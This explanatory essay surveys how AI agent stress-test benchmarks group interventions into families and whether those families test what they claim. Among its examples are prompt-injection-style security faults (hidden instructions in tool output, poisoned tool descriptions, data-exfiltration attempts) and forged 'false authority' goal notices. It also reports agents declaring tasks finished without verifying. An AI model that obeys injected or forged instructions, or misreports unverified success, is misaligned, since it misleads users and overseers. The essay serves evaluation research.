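# Intervention families for stress-testing AI agents, and how to check that each tests what it claims

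## Intervention families and what it means for one to be valid

In a stress test, an AI agent does the same task twice, and the tester changes one thing before the second run, such as making a tool fail or a document out of date. The tester then compares the scores. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, can include hundreds of these changes, grouped into families. Each family is usually labeled with the ability it is meant to test, such as fault recovery or verification. That label can be wrong even when scores fall exactly as the tester expected.

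An agent, in this setting, is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps.

### One task and three changes

The example here is an airline's customer-service agent, modeled on *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent books, changes and cancels flights and handles refunds under a written policy. For instance, the policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. The agent's tools are functions it can call, with separate ones for looking up a reservation, cancelling it and refunding money. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction describing the customer's goal, as *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same design, explains.

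Suppose a customer wants to cancel her flight, and the current rules entitle her to half the fare. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, describes how the grader, the program that scores the run, decides whether the agent succeeded. The booking database must end in exactly the state produced by replaying a list of reference actions on a fresh copy, and the agent must have told the customer every fact the case requires. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but that judgement has zero weight in the score. An agent that refunds the right amount without first asking the customer to confirm can therefore still get full marks, so testing whether agents ask permission requires a different grader.

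The tester can change one thing about this task. In one version, the first call to the refund tool returns "Tool execution timed out", the message that *AgentRobustBench* (2026) uses for tool failures. A good agent checks whether the refund went through and tries again if it did not. In another, the context (the text the model is given as it works) includes an old policy document that promises a refund of the full fare. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as an example of stale information leading to an irreversible payment that current rules prohibit. In a third, the customer changes her mind halfway through and asks to move the flight to Friday instead of cancelling it. The timeout and the old policy do not change what the final database should be, but the customer's new request does, so the tester has to write new reference actions for it.

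Each of these changes is an *intervention*, one deliberate change to a task's inputs, tools, environment or goal. A *variant* is one concrete intervention written for one task, here this timeout on this refund for this customer. Interventions form an *intervention family* when they share a mechanism and their designers claim they test the same property. This *target property* is an ability or disposition, such as checking that an action took effect. The run without the intervention is the *clean run*, and the run with it is the *intervention run*.

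A family is defined by a mechanism and the behaviour it tests, and the mechanism is easier to confirm. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 variants in 29 families for agents that operate websites. In one family, called fabricated success, the site returns an apparently successful response while nothing changes on the server, so a good agent re-reads the relevant data before it declares the job done. Anyone can confirm this mechanism by reading the code, but the claim that the family tests verification is an interpretation. Yin and colleagues assign each variant one main recovery behaviour, but they note that recovery can involve more than one and that the labels serve only to organise the catalogue and the analysis. Other designers group interventions by where the change occurs or by the kind of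 error it introduces, and get different families from similar material.

### Fault injection and CheckList

The method draws on two earlier practices. One is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest still works. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this practice to AI agents. They borrow it from safety-critical engineering, where aviation and car makers test how their systems respond to failed sensors and extreme conditions. They run all the tasks normally, run them again with tool timeouts and error responses, and divide the accuracy with faults by the accuracy without them. An operator can use this ratio to judge how well the agent handles the faults, but not to identify which ability failed.

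The other ancestor does try to name abilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language programs using a grid whose rows are linguistic capabilities, such as negation or vocabulary, and whose columns are kinds of test. Two of these kinds alter an existing input, an idea that comes from metamorphic testing in software. Metamorphic testing checks whether the outputs for two related inputs relate as they should, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer for either.

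In an *invariance test*, the answer should not change. For example, swapping one place name for another in a tweet should not affect whether a program rates it as positive or negative, but one commercial product failed this test on 20.8% of cases. In a *directional expectation test*, the answer should move in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the rating more positive. When Ribeiro and colleagues added negative phrases like this, the same product's rating became noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time.

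For the airline agent, the timeout and the old policy are invariance tests for the final database, and the change of mind is a directional test. Unlike the tests in CheckList, the timeout test requires the agent to change its behaviour to reach the same outcome. An agent that continues exactly as it did in the clean run may leave the customer unpaid.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that evidence of adaptive reasoning has to combine stability under changes that should not matter with sensitivity to changes that should. The airline agent could do well on tests of either stability or sensitivity and still fail the other kind. If it ignores everything after the customer's first message, it will not be misled by old policy documents, but it will cancel the flight of a customer who has just asked to keep it. If it obeys whatever it read last, it will keep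 the flight but also follow the old policy documents.

### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure is the *paired drop*, the difference between two scores of the same agent on the same task:

paired drop = clean score − intervention score

Testers average the drop in score over many tasks. Xu and colleagues tested models on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. One of them, Hunyuan-3-High, scored 64.0 on clean tasks and 54.1 under intervention, a drop of 9.9 points.

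*Relative degradation* divides the drop by the clean score:

relative degradation = 100 × (clean score − intervention score) / clean score

For the same model this gives 100 × 9.9 / 64.0 = 15.5%.

The two measures can disagree. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use across software applications, Hunyuan-3-High fell from 16.0 to 8.3. That is a smaller drop in points (7.7) but a relative degradation three times as large (48.1%). Xu and colleagues divide by the clean score because a model that starts low has few points to lose and would otherwise look robust. Points, ratios and log-odds are all defensible, and the choice matters most when comparing intervention families.

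Both formulas attribute the whole difference to the intervention, which is correct only if nothing else differs between the conditions. Yin and colleagues keep the instruction, starting state and success criterion the same, and start every run with a fresh server state, browser and conversation so that the agent remembers nothing from one condition to the other.

### Three claims, and the evidence for each

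People draw three different conclusions from such numbers, each stronger than the one before:

1. The intervention lowers the agent's score.
2. It does so because the agent lacks the target property.
3. The agent is weaker on one family than on another.

To show that scores fall, a tester needs a reliable grader and enough paired runs to rule out chance. The existing evidence that they fall is fairly strong. Xu and colleagues tested ten models, and all of them performed worse on both benchmarks, by an average of 21.8% on one and 26.4% on the other. In tests by Yin and colleagues, the pass rates of the six main agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points.

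The claim can still fail for ordinary reasons. The clean task may be broken. *J-tau* reports that the original tau-bench, even after several revisions, still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no fixed correct answer. The grader can also produce the effect by itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) preregistered the hypothesis that escalating stress harms agents more than constant stress of the same average level. The preregistered scorer confirmed it, but the difference vanished when the same runs were checked against the ground truth, and GPT-5's submitted data was equally correct in both conditions. The whole effect came from a judge's ratings of qualities that the ground truth does not measure.

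Most of the problems arise with the second claim. Say the airline agent completes fewer refunds when the tool times out. If it never retries, "poor fault recovery" is a reasonable description. But it may retry sensibly and run out of steps. Or it may retry without checking whether the first payment went through and pay the customer twice, which is closer to a failure of verification. The grader gives zero in all three cases. Xu and colleagues list the possible origins of a change in task success: interpreting what the user wants, following instructions, selecting from the context, using tools, and adapting to the current state.

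The scores alone are not enough to tell these apart. Before any agent runs, people can judge whether each variant requires the target property and little else. The trace, which records every message and tool call, can show whether the agent encountered the fault and what it did next. The tester can also make the fault worse in only one respect and see whether failures increase. A control variant that adds the same number of steps but does not require the target property would also help. Kim and Kim warn that a change in behaviour is not enough, since random sampling or repeated attempts can produce one. They want the part of the behaviour that changes to correspond to the part of the evidence that the tester altered.

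To say that an agent is weaker on one family than on another, a tester needs all of this for both families, plus some reason to think that the two were equally hard and that their scores share a scale. For example, Yin and colleagues found that interventions that call for exploration, by hiding the obvious way to do something, lowered the average score by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small drop doesn't show that agents are strong at exploration, because they already did worst on these tasks on the unmodified websites, with an average clean score of 0.53 against 0.60 to 0.78 for the other groups. Of the tasks that an agent solved in the clean run, exploration interventions still made it fail 33.7%. The ranking can also depend on the underlying tasks. Xu and colleagues found that changes to written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while changes to the user's message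 did the most on Toolathlon, so a profile of weaknesses from one benchmark may not hold on another.

### Construct validity

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of people. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a tester should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was *construct validity*, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A *construct* is an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. Construct validity is in question whenever someone interprets a score as a measure of such an attribute and no independent measure of it is fully adequate, as with anxiety in people or fault recovery in agents.

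Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test, X, that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using X only to predict sweating is uncontroversial, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to dispute, because X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others, because they make it hard to maintain that X measures ambition.

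The same is true of a paired drop. Reporting that an agent completes fewer refunds when the tool times out requires no theory, but concluding that it is poor at fault recovery requires ruling out other explanations. Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching people take the test. If many errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the question, a low score means something other than it seemed to. Reading an agent's trace serves the same purpose. Cronbach and Meehl add that a statistically significant result does not settle validity, because the task is to state how valid the interpretation is. On this view, it makes little sense to label a family simply valid or invalid.

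Messick (*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, 1995) holds that validity is a property of how people interpret a test's scores, not of the test itself. The same timeout variants can support the claim "this agent copes when its first call times out" without supporting "this agent recovers from faults". Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test is too narrow, as when a family includes only first-call timeouts and omits tools that stay broken or return half an answer. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something the test isn't meant to measure affects the score. It can make the test too hard, as when the old policy document is forty pages long and the agent fails because it reads long documents poorly, or too easy, as when the wording of a fake error message reveals that it is fake. Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is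 open to dispute. Skill in communicating mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of "mathematical power". People could similarly dispute whether using few steps is part of fault recovery.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this tradition to agent evaluation. Among other things, it calls for convergent evidence, that scores correlate with measures of related properties, and discriminant evidence, that they don't correlate with measures of unrelated ones. For intervention families, this would mean that an agent's results on timeouts correlate more strongly with its results on other tool faults than with its results on outdated policies.

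Psychologists correlate scores over hundreds of people, but Xu and colleagues had only ten models, and the positive correlation they found between general capability and robustness never reached statistical significance. Testers can, however, wipe an agent's memory and repeat a task from an identical start. People remember the tasks, and when Yin and colleagues' volunteers repeated them immediately, their pass rate under intervention rose from 66.4% to 75.0%. Because experiments are easy to run on agents and correlations across so few models are weak evidence, validity arguments will probably have to rely more on paired runs and traces than they do in psychology.

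*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how often benchmark makers examine validity. The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks and scoring, and what its makers concluded.

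Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the thing they measured, though 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, a generous count that includes articles whose only evidence was a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are less precise than they look, because when two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The intervention benchmarks for agents described above also came out after 2024, so the review covers the practices they grew out of but doesn't assess the benchmarks themselves.

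Two of Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations apply directly to intervention families. One is to measure only the target phenomenon, by testing the other skills the task requires separately. The other is to analyse the errors. If the failures are in what the benchmark was meant to measure, they support its validity, and if they have other causes, the benchmark may need changing. For the airline agent, error analysis means reading the failed timeout runs and counting how many failed because the agent never retried.

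## How interventions are sorted into families

Benchmark designers sort interventions into families by where the change enters, how it corrupts the information, how visible it is, what the agent must do to recover, or what response would be correct. Most combine two of these rules. The same interventions can be grouped quite differently under each rule, so a timeout, an out-of-date policy and a false success message may belong to one family or to three. Some of the rules involve no claim about the agent's abilities.

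### Where the change enters

AgentPerturb, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, starts from the four parts of the agent's input that a tester can edit, called targets. The user utterance states the goal. The procedural specification consists of the policies, procedures and skill documents that govern the work. The carried-over context is what the agent inherits from earlier interaction, such as dialogue history, summaries and retrieved memory. The tool contract describes each tool's name, arguments and return fields. Each intervention edits one target and leaves the other three unchanged.

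The tool contract covers only the description that the agent reads before it calls a tool, not what the tool returns. A tester can hide a required argument, but the scheme has no target for a refund tool that times out. When they compare other benchmarks with their own, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a change to a tool's output or to the environment can have a type of corruption without having a target.

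Yin and colleagues also sort interventions by place, but their benchmark, BreakingWeb, uses four layers of a web application. The seed layer is content already on the site when the page loads, such as a phishing email. The server layer restructures that content once, for example by scrambling timestamps. The network layer intercepts requests while the agent works, and can return an error or a forged success. The client layer changes the page inside the browser, for example so that a click does nothing. Yin and colleagues put each intervention at the layer where the real failure would occur, because no single injection method can imitate every failure. For example, code in the page can fake an error message but not the delays of a real network failure, and code on the network can't hide a button.

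About 40% of their variants use two or three layers at once. In one shopping variant, three decoy cables cost the same as the cheapest item, $7.99, and the network drops the first two add-to-cart requests while reporting success. That variant belongs to two layers and two families, so a failed run alone does not show which change caused the failure.

*AgentRobustBench* treats tool use as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of acting without full information, and sorts interventions by the part of the model where they add noise. At each step, the world is in a state s that the agent cannot fully see, including what the user really wants and which services are working. The agent receives an observation o that depends on s and chooses an action a, here a tool call with its arguments. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, and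 a reward R(s, a) scores the action. The benchmark has 4 types of noise in the observation, such as typos and paraphrases; 6 in the set of actions, such as duplicate tools; 6 in the reward, such as misleading notes on a tool's cost or speed; and 6 in the transition, such as errors on the first tool call.

The families are not divided strictly by place. The reward interventions edit text about the tools, which the agent reads as part of its observation, and don't change how its actions are scored. Paraphrasing a tool's description counts as observation noise, while adding something misleading to the same description counts as reward noise, so the distinction depends on whether the edit preserves the meaning. Observation noise reduced the tested models' accuracy by less than 5%, and reward noise reduced it by roughly 40%. Much of that gap may be due to the difference between harmless and harmful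 wording rather than a difference between two channels.

### How the information is corrupted

Xu and colleagues keep harm and place apart by adding a second axis. An intervention is *missing* if it removes information the agent needs, *redundant* if it adds irrelevant information that leaves the solution unchanged, and *incorrect* if it replaces valid information with something false, inconsistent or incompatible with the interface. Crossing the three types with the four targets gives AgentPerturb's 12 families. They illustrate all 12 with one coding task:

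| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User utterance | Drop the requested cache lifetime | Add an earlier request about deployment | Name the release branch instead of main |
| Procedure | Leave out a required approval | Keep an old review workflow next to the current policy | Put merging before testing |
| Context | Drop the earlier error trace | Carry over talk about another repository | Credit a setting to the wrong module |
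| Tool contract | Hide a required argument | List the same operation under several names | Advertise a function name that the server does not recognise |

Agents' failures may not follow the categories in a grid like this. Xu and colleagues partly tested whether they do. For 75 combinations of model and task, they computed how much each family lowered the score, then correlated these drops in score between families after removing the effects of the clean score and of the model. The average correlation was .45 for families with the same target, .37 for families with the same type, and .39 for families that shared neither. They conclude that sensitivity follows the target more than the type.

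There is only thin evidence that interventions with the same target correlate more strongly than interventions of the same type. The difference in correlation is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.15, and the most strongly correlated pair (missing context and incorrect user utterances, at 0.66) shares neither a target nor a type. Sharing a type doesn't seem to predict correlation at all. If "missing information" were a single weakness in these agents, removing information in two different places should hurt performance on roughly the same tasks, with more overlap than two unrelated changes would show.

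The family definitions also cover more than the variants do. AgentPerturb generates its variants by prompting a language model for realistic errors in spelling, naming or configuration, and the prompt forbids changing the value of any number, date or amount. Read strictly, this allows a variant that misnames the refund tool but not one that states the wrong refund amount. The outdated refund policy, which Xu and colleagues use to motivate the benchmark, could then hardly appear in the "incorrect procedure" family. That family would be narrower than its name implies, a problem Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

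### How visible the fault is

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, base their scheme on whether a fault comes with an error message, as a timeout does and a week-old price does not. Their workbench records every tool response in a clean run of an agent, then replays the run with exactly one response changed. They sort the changes into three categories of four faults each.

Tool-execution faults are timeouts, API errors, refused permissions, and changes in the format of a response. Data-quality faults, which carry no error code, are stale data, contradictory data, an answer to the wrong question, and an empty result. In one stale-data scenario, the user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The only clue is the year, which appears in a separate field of the response. Security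 faults are a hidden instruction in a tool's output, a poisoned tool description, a false claim, and an attempt to make the agent send data to an outside address.

Mazumder and Lia describe all three categories as differing in visibility, but this fits only the first two. The security faults share hostile intent more than a level of visibility, since a hidden instruction may be easier or harder to spot than a stale figure. Unlike a plain list of faults, Mazumder and Lia's scheme gives a pass criterion for each one. After a timeout, the agent must acknowledge the failure and not invent a value. After a refused permission, it must report the refusal and not look for a way round it. With stale data, it must flag that the figure may be out of date. It must treat an empty result as an absence of information, not as a "no".

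In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort tool faults by visibility and persistence, which gives four modes in their benchmark, ToolMaze. An *explicit* fault returns an error that a program can recognise, while an *implicit* one returns a well-formed response with wrong content, such as a negative stock count. A *transient* fault affects only the first call, and a *permanent* one affects every call to that tool.

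A fault's visibility determines whether the agent has to detect it, and its persistence determines what will fix it. Retrying fixes a transient fault, but a permanent one calls for another route to the same result, if one exists. ToolMaze builds its tasks as graphs of tool calls so that the designers know every valid route in advance. Its simplest tasks have only one route, so an agent that meets a permanent fault on them should stop gracefully. The same permanent fault therefore tests whether the agent switches routes when the task has another one, and whether it stops when the task doesn't.

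The agent also can't tell at first which case it is in. Zhu and colleagues give the same example, an HTTP 404 ("not found") error, for both explicit modes, so an agent that gets one may have to retry to learn whether the fault persists. One retry is sensible in either mode, and only after that do the modes call for different responses.

Other researchers can use such a grid to choose tasks from specific categories. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) draws 80 ToolMaze tasks, 20 from each combination of the two implicit modes with the two most complex kinds of task graph. Without a grid, a sample of "silent tool failures" might consist largely of faults that one retry would fix.

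### What behaviour recovery requires

BreakingWeb's layers record where the environment changes. Yin and colleagues add a label for how the agent must adapt, choosing among seven behaviours that they call cognitive primitives:

| Behaviour | What the agent must do | Typical interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Pick the right item or control among distractions | Decoys, phishing emails |
| Planning | Order the sub-goals and revise them on new information | Missing prerequisites |
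| State tracking | Keep count of what is done and what is pending | Shuffled lists, stale responses |
| Backtracking | Notice a blocked path, go back and try another | Conflicts, planted wrong answers |
| Patience | Wait or retry at a suitable rate | Slow or failing responses |
| Exploration | Find another way when the obvious one is blocked | Hidden controls |
| Verification | Check that an action had its intended effect | Silent failures, false "Saved" messages |

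The list has seven behaviours, chosen under two constraints. It had to cover the failures reported in earlier studies of agents, and the behaviours had to be distinct enough for each variant to have one main label. A shorter list would merge behaviours that were meant to be kept apart, such as verification and backtracking, while a longer one would leave many variants with two labels of equal weight. These reasons concern convenience and coverage, and don't show that agents have seven separate abilities.

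Yin and colleagues grouped 48 pieces of injection code into 29 families by how the code works, not by the seven behaviours. Decoy notifications on one site and decoy orders on another therefore count as one family, and six patterns of delay count as another. Three of the 29 families have no variants in the released catalogue, and another three (decoys, fabricated success and stale responses) account for more than half of the injections.

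Each variant has its own behaviour label, so one family can have several. Temporary server errors appear under both backtracking and patience, and scrambled timestamps appear under both planning and state tracking. The shopping variant with the $7.99 cables is labelled grounding because its main difficulty is the tie in price, although the agent must also verify that the cable reached the cart. A score on "fabricated success" and a score on "verification" cover overlapping sets of runs.

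### What response is correct

Designers can also sort interventions by what a good agent would end up doing, which is broadly to continue the original task, ask the user, switch to a new goal, or refuse. ToolMaze's retrying and rerouting are ways of continuing the original task.

In AgentPerturb's redundant families, the agent should mostly carry on, since the added material changes nothing. In its missing families, the agent may need to ask for information. When an omission makes it impossible to finish the task directly, Xu and colleagues adapt the scoring so that the agent must request the information before a simulated user supplies it. But a type of corruption does not always have a single correct response. In one finance task, they delete a company's trading multiple from the notes that the agent inherits, but the number still appears twice in a slide deck the agent can open. The agent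 could find the number by rereading the deck, and the protocol would also give it credit for asking.

Switching and refusing are harder to tell apart, because the messages that call for them can look alike. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) simulates a relief operation in which three agents repair a water network. In its "replacement" family, an authorised notice changes the goal from repair to delivering bottled water, and the agents should adopt the new goal and pass it on. In its "false authority" family, a notice supposedly from a human has no verified origin and no authorisation, so the agents should continue the repairs.

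A scripted policy that trusts every notice adopted the forged ones 18 times. Another policy, which acknowledges notices without acting on them, never adopts a forgery but keeps working toward a goal that its principals have replaced. A tester who used only one of the two families would give one of these policies good marks for a fixed habit. The airline agent has the same problem, since it either ignores everything new or obeys whatever it read last.

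Kim and colleagues built four more families, each designed to measure something different. In the first, the goal changes while earlier duties and a ban on a shortcut still apply, to test whether the agents respect them. In the second, a road closes but the goal stays the same, so the agents need a new plan. In the third, agents join and leave. In the fourth, one agent temporarily loses contact with the others.

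What counts as correct is a judgement that depends on the setting. Under Mazumder and Lia's criterion for contradictory data, an agent should acknowledge the conflict and not pick one side. But the airline agent with two policies, one of them expired, should pick the current one.

### ReliabilityBench's axes and Kim and colleagues' record

Some designers place each test along several dimensions at once. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, uses three, which he writes as k, ε and λ. The number k is how many times the agent repeats the same task, and the score is the probability that every repetition succeeds:

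pass^k = P(all k runs succeed)

If runs were independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a pass² of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The second dimension, ε, measures how far the tester has altered the wording of the request. Each kind of alteration has a weight, and ε is the sum of the weights of those applied. The third, λ, sets the chance that a tool call meets a fault. Together they form what Gupta calls a reliability surface:

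R(k, ε, λ) = the average pass^k over tasks reworded at level ε, with faults at level λ

Only ε and λ involve interventions. The k axis measures how consistent the agent is when a task is repeated unchanged. Both ε and λ combine changes that place different demands on the agent. For example, ε includes synonyms and changes of date format, which an agent can ignore, but also mid-task corrections, in which the user takes back something just said and the agent has to follow the later version. A low score at high ε could come from either kind of change.

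The λ axis draws on eight fault types, from dropped connections to stale data, and Gupta records whether a retry can fix each one. A retry can fix a temporary rate limit, for example, but not a suspended account. In his pseudocode, faults that a retry can fix return an error message, while all others return an altered version of the tool's real output, so the visible faults are always the ones a retry can fix. If agents do worse on the other faults, it is unclear whether they failed to notice the fault or failed to find a way around it. ToolMaze's grid avoids this problem by crossing whether a fault is visible with whether a retry can fix it.

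Kim and colleagues go furthest towards describing interventions without sorting them into families. They specify seven attributes for each intervention: target, operation, origin and authority, timing, observability, propagation, and preserved obligations. In a basic replacement case, the target is the official goal and the operation replaces repair with delivery. The notice has a verified origin and an authorised issuer. The change comes at the third time step, and only one of the three agents is told at first. The others learn of it only if agents relay the news, and each message takes one to three steps to arrive. After the change, each agent still has one other duty, and the shortcut is still banned.

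A record like this lets a tester form families afterwards, for instance by grouping everything that only one agent can observe. It also shows what an experiment has left out. Kim and colleagues store verified origin and authorisation as separate fields, but their legitimate notices have both and their forged notices have neither, so their results can't show which of the two an agent relies on.

### An old refund policy and a false "saved" message

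Most people would call both of these events misleading information. In one, an airline agent reads an expired policy that promises a full refund, but the current rules allow half. In the other, an agent submits a form and the site replies "Saved" although nothing has changed on the server.

| Scheme | Old refund policy | False "saved" message |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, target | Procedure, or context if it comes from memory | None |
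| Xu and colleagues, type | Incorrect if it replaces the current policy, redundant if it sits beside it | Incorrect |
| Yin and colleagues, layer | Seed, or network if a lookup returns it | Network |
| *AgentRobustBench* | Observation | Transition and observation together |
| Mazumder and Lia | Stale data, or contradiction if the agent sees both policies | No exact match, the nearest being a false claim |
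| Zhu and colleagues | Implicit and permanent, if a tool returns it | Implicit, and either transient or permanent |
| Gupta | Stale data, on the λ axis | λ axis, with no matching fault type |
| Yin and colleagues, behaviour | State tracking | Verification |
| Correct response | Carry on under the current rules and refuse the full refund | Check, save again and carry on |

Several of these placements are debatable. An expired policy next to the current one resembles Xu and colleagues' example of a redundant procedure, an old review workflow. But they define redundant information as irrelevant to the task, and a policy that would give this customer twice the money is relevant. The false message involves two components of the decision process, because the action fails to change the state and the observation then indicates that it did. *AgentRobustBench* has no intervention that does both, and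 all six of its transition faults return an error.

Sorting by corruption or visibility puts the old policy and the false message in the same family, since both can count as incorrect and both are silent. Sorting by what the agent has to do separates them. To handle the old policy, the agent must notice that two documents disagree and work out which is in force, possibly before it has acted. To handle the false message, it must recheck something it has just changed. An agent might well do one reliably and never do the other, and averaging the two into a single score for a "silent faults" family would hide that difference.

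The seven-attribute record shows another difference between the two events. Both are only reports about the world, so neither changes what anyone has asked for. But the old policy is a genuine document that no longer has authority. Kim and colleagues' forged and legitimate notices don't test this combination of real origin and no current permission.

### Mechanism labels and property labels

Targets, corruption types, layers, components of a decision process and fault types all describe the mechanism of an intervention, which is what the tester did. Such a label can be wrong because of a clerical mistake, but not because of how agents perform. If agents that always re-read the server's data failed on fabricated success as often as agents that never do, we would seriously doubt that the family tests verification, but it would still be a network-layer family that returns forged responses.

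That second claim describes a property, as do Yin and colleagues' seven behaviours and the recovery strategies that Zhu and colleagues attach to their modes. A property label predicts something about how agents succeed and fail, and evidence can contradict it. The visibility schemes involve both mechanism and property. Whether a response contains an error code is a fact about the mechanism, but judging whether an agent could realistically have noticed the fault requires evidence about agents or people. A label for the correct response can be refuted by someone who knows the airline's rules, but not by scores.

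Mechanism schemes also make empirical claims, such as Xu and colleagues' finding about targets, which better data could overturn. That finding is about which families behave alike, and it doesn't show what any of them measures. Two families might correlate strongly only because both make the agent read more text.

Sorting by mechanism is useful for a developer who wants to know whether, for example, duplicate tool names will break a product. *AgentRobustBench* sorts this way and ties each of its 22 types to a documented failure, usually a bug report from a widely used agent framework. Mechanism labels become a problem when someone names a family after a property without arguing that it tests that property.

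A tester who wants to make the stronger claim should label the target property separately for each variant and its task, because the mechanism alone doesn't determine which property is tested. In ToolMaze, for example, the task graph determines whether a permanent fault tests switching or stopping. If a family needs both a shared mechanism and a shared target property, then fabricated success, as Yin and colleagues catalogue it, is several families. One of its variants asks the agent to return an item on a shopping site. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted the return, received a forged success response and declared the job finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status. It had completed the same task in the clean run. The variant is labelled as a test of backtracking, but Yin and colleagues point out that the agent's mistake was failing to re-read the order.

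## Judging the test cases: admission rules, raters and human solvers

People can judge a variant before any agent attempts it. They can check whether the task still has a right answer, whether an agent could notice the change, and whether handling it requires the ability the variant is meant to test. They can also try to solve the task themselves. Designers turn some of these judgements into *admission checks*, which a variant must pass before it enters the benchmark. Without these checks, a variant can produce a large paired drop simply because it is broken.

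### BreakingWeb's five rules

Yin and colleagues admit a variant only if it satisfies five rules. Their appendix justifies each rule, mostly by describing a kind of variant whose paired drop would be hard to interpret.

A variant has to be *deterministic*, meaning that the same seed (the number that fixes every random choice) always produces the same intervention. This lets other testers reproduce the drop in performance. It also has to be *realistic*, meaning that it matches a problem real users meet, such as a slow network, a phishing email or a temporary server error.

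The changed state must also be *detectable*, which means it must show in the page's underlying structure, in the status code the server returns, or in a form's contents when someone reads them back. Yin and colleagues argue that if it showed nowhere, the variant would test luck. But an agent receives only part of what the website produces. The text-based agents get a list of the visible elements on the page, its address and any error from their last action. Other agents get only the instruction and a screenshot. A change that showed only in a status code would satisfy the rule but give neither kind of agent anything to notice.

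A *recoverable* variant is one that a competent agent can work around with a limited number of extra actions. Requiring variants to be recoverable makes sense because an impossible one would make every agent fail and produce the largest drop in the catalogue. Yin and colleagues defend the rule differently, saying that a variant that blocked the task completely would also block the clean run and so produce no drop. That doesn't follow, because the clean run uses the unmodified site.

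The fifth rule is the one that bears on the property label. Each variant must have one primary behaviour out of the seven in the catalogue, and the task and the variant together may involve at most two:

|T ∪ {p}| ≤ 2

Here T is the set of behaviours that the designers list for the original task, and p is the behaviour they assign to the variant. They list one or two behaviours for every task, and in 514 of the 519 pairs p is already in T. The union is then just T and the condition holds automatically, so it can exclude something only in the other five pairs.

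The formula also counts labels rather than the behaviours a variant requires. The shopping variant with the $7.99 cables has a count of one because it shares the label "grounding" with its original task, even though the agent must also verify the cart. A variant could require three or four behaviours and still have a count of one.

The formula therefore needs to be supplemented by human review. Four annotators reviewed the variants, with at least two on each, and judged whether the variant required the behaviour on its label and whether it was detectable, recoverable and realistic. A third reviewer settled disagreements. The log records 48 flags that needed settling, equal to 9.2% of the variants. Yin and colleagues point out that this number measures how much reviewing took place, not agreement on the labels. They don't report how often two reviewers independently chose the same behaviour.

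### A variant with four right answers

The cable variant passed both the rules and the reviewers, even though several items tie for the correct answer. The user asks for the cheapest item in the electronics category. On the unmodified site, that is a single cable, and the other electronics the task adds cost at least $15. The variant adds three decoys at the same price as the cable, and one of them is a pack of two.

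The grader still accepts only the original cable, and any other product in the cart counts against the agent. The user's request gives no reason to prefer the original over the other three, so an agent that buys the two-pack has done what the user asked but still fails. The change is visible, repeatable and realistic, and it has one label. It arguably breaks only the rule on recoverability, because the agent cannot find out which of four equally cheap products the grader accepts, however many extra actions it takes.

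Yin and colleagues state that the correct item always differs from its decoys in some attribute, but that helps only when the user's request mentions the attribute. We can't tell from one example how often requests leave it out. Decoys are the largest family in the catalogue, with 294 of its 963 injections, so the other decoys would be worth checking by hand.

A sixth rule would cover this case by requiring that the request and what the agent can find out together determine the answer the grader accepts. In the airline example, the task meets this rule if the agent can look up the current refund policy, and breaks it if the agent can reach only the outdated one.

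### When one model writes the edit and another checks it

Xu and colleagues needed one variant from each of 12 families for 25 tasks on each of two benchmarks, or 600 in total. They used language models to write and check the edits.

The process has four steps. First, a model reads the clean task and chooses which part of the input to change and how to corrupt it. Next, a model writes the edit, guided by examples. Its prompt asks for a version that a careless agent would follow and a careful agent would find suspicious. If the edit removes something the agent needs, the scoring then changes so that the agent can ask for it. Finally, a separate model, the verifier, reads the clean task, the edit and the scoring, and makes four checks:

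1. Only the chosen part of the input has changed.
2. The goal and the expected answer are the same as before.
3. At least one way of reaching that answer remains.
4. The task still runs.

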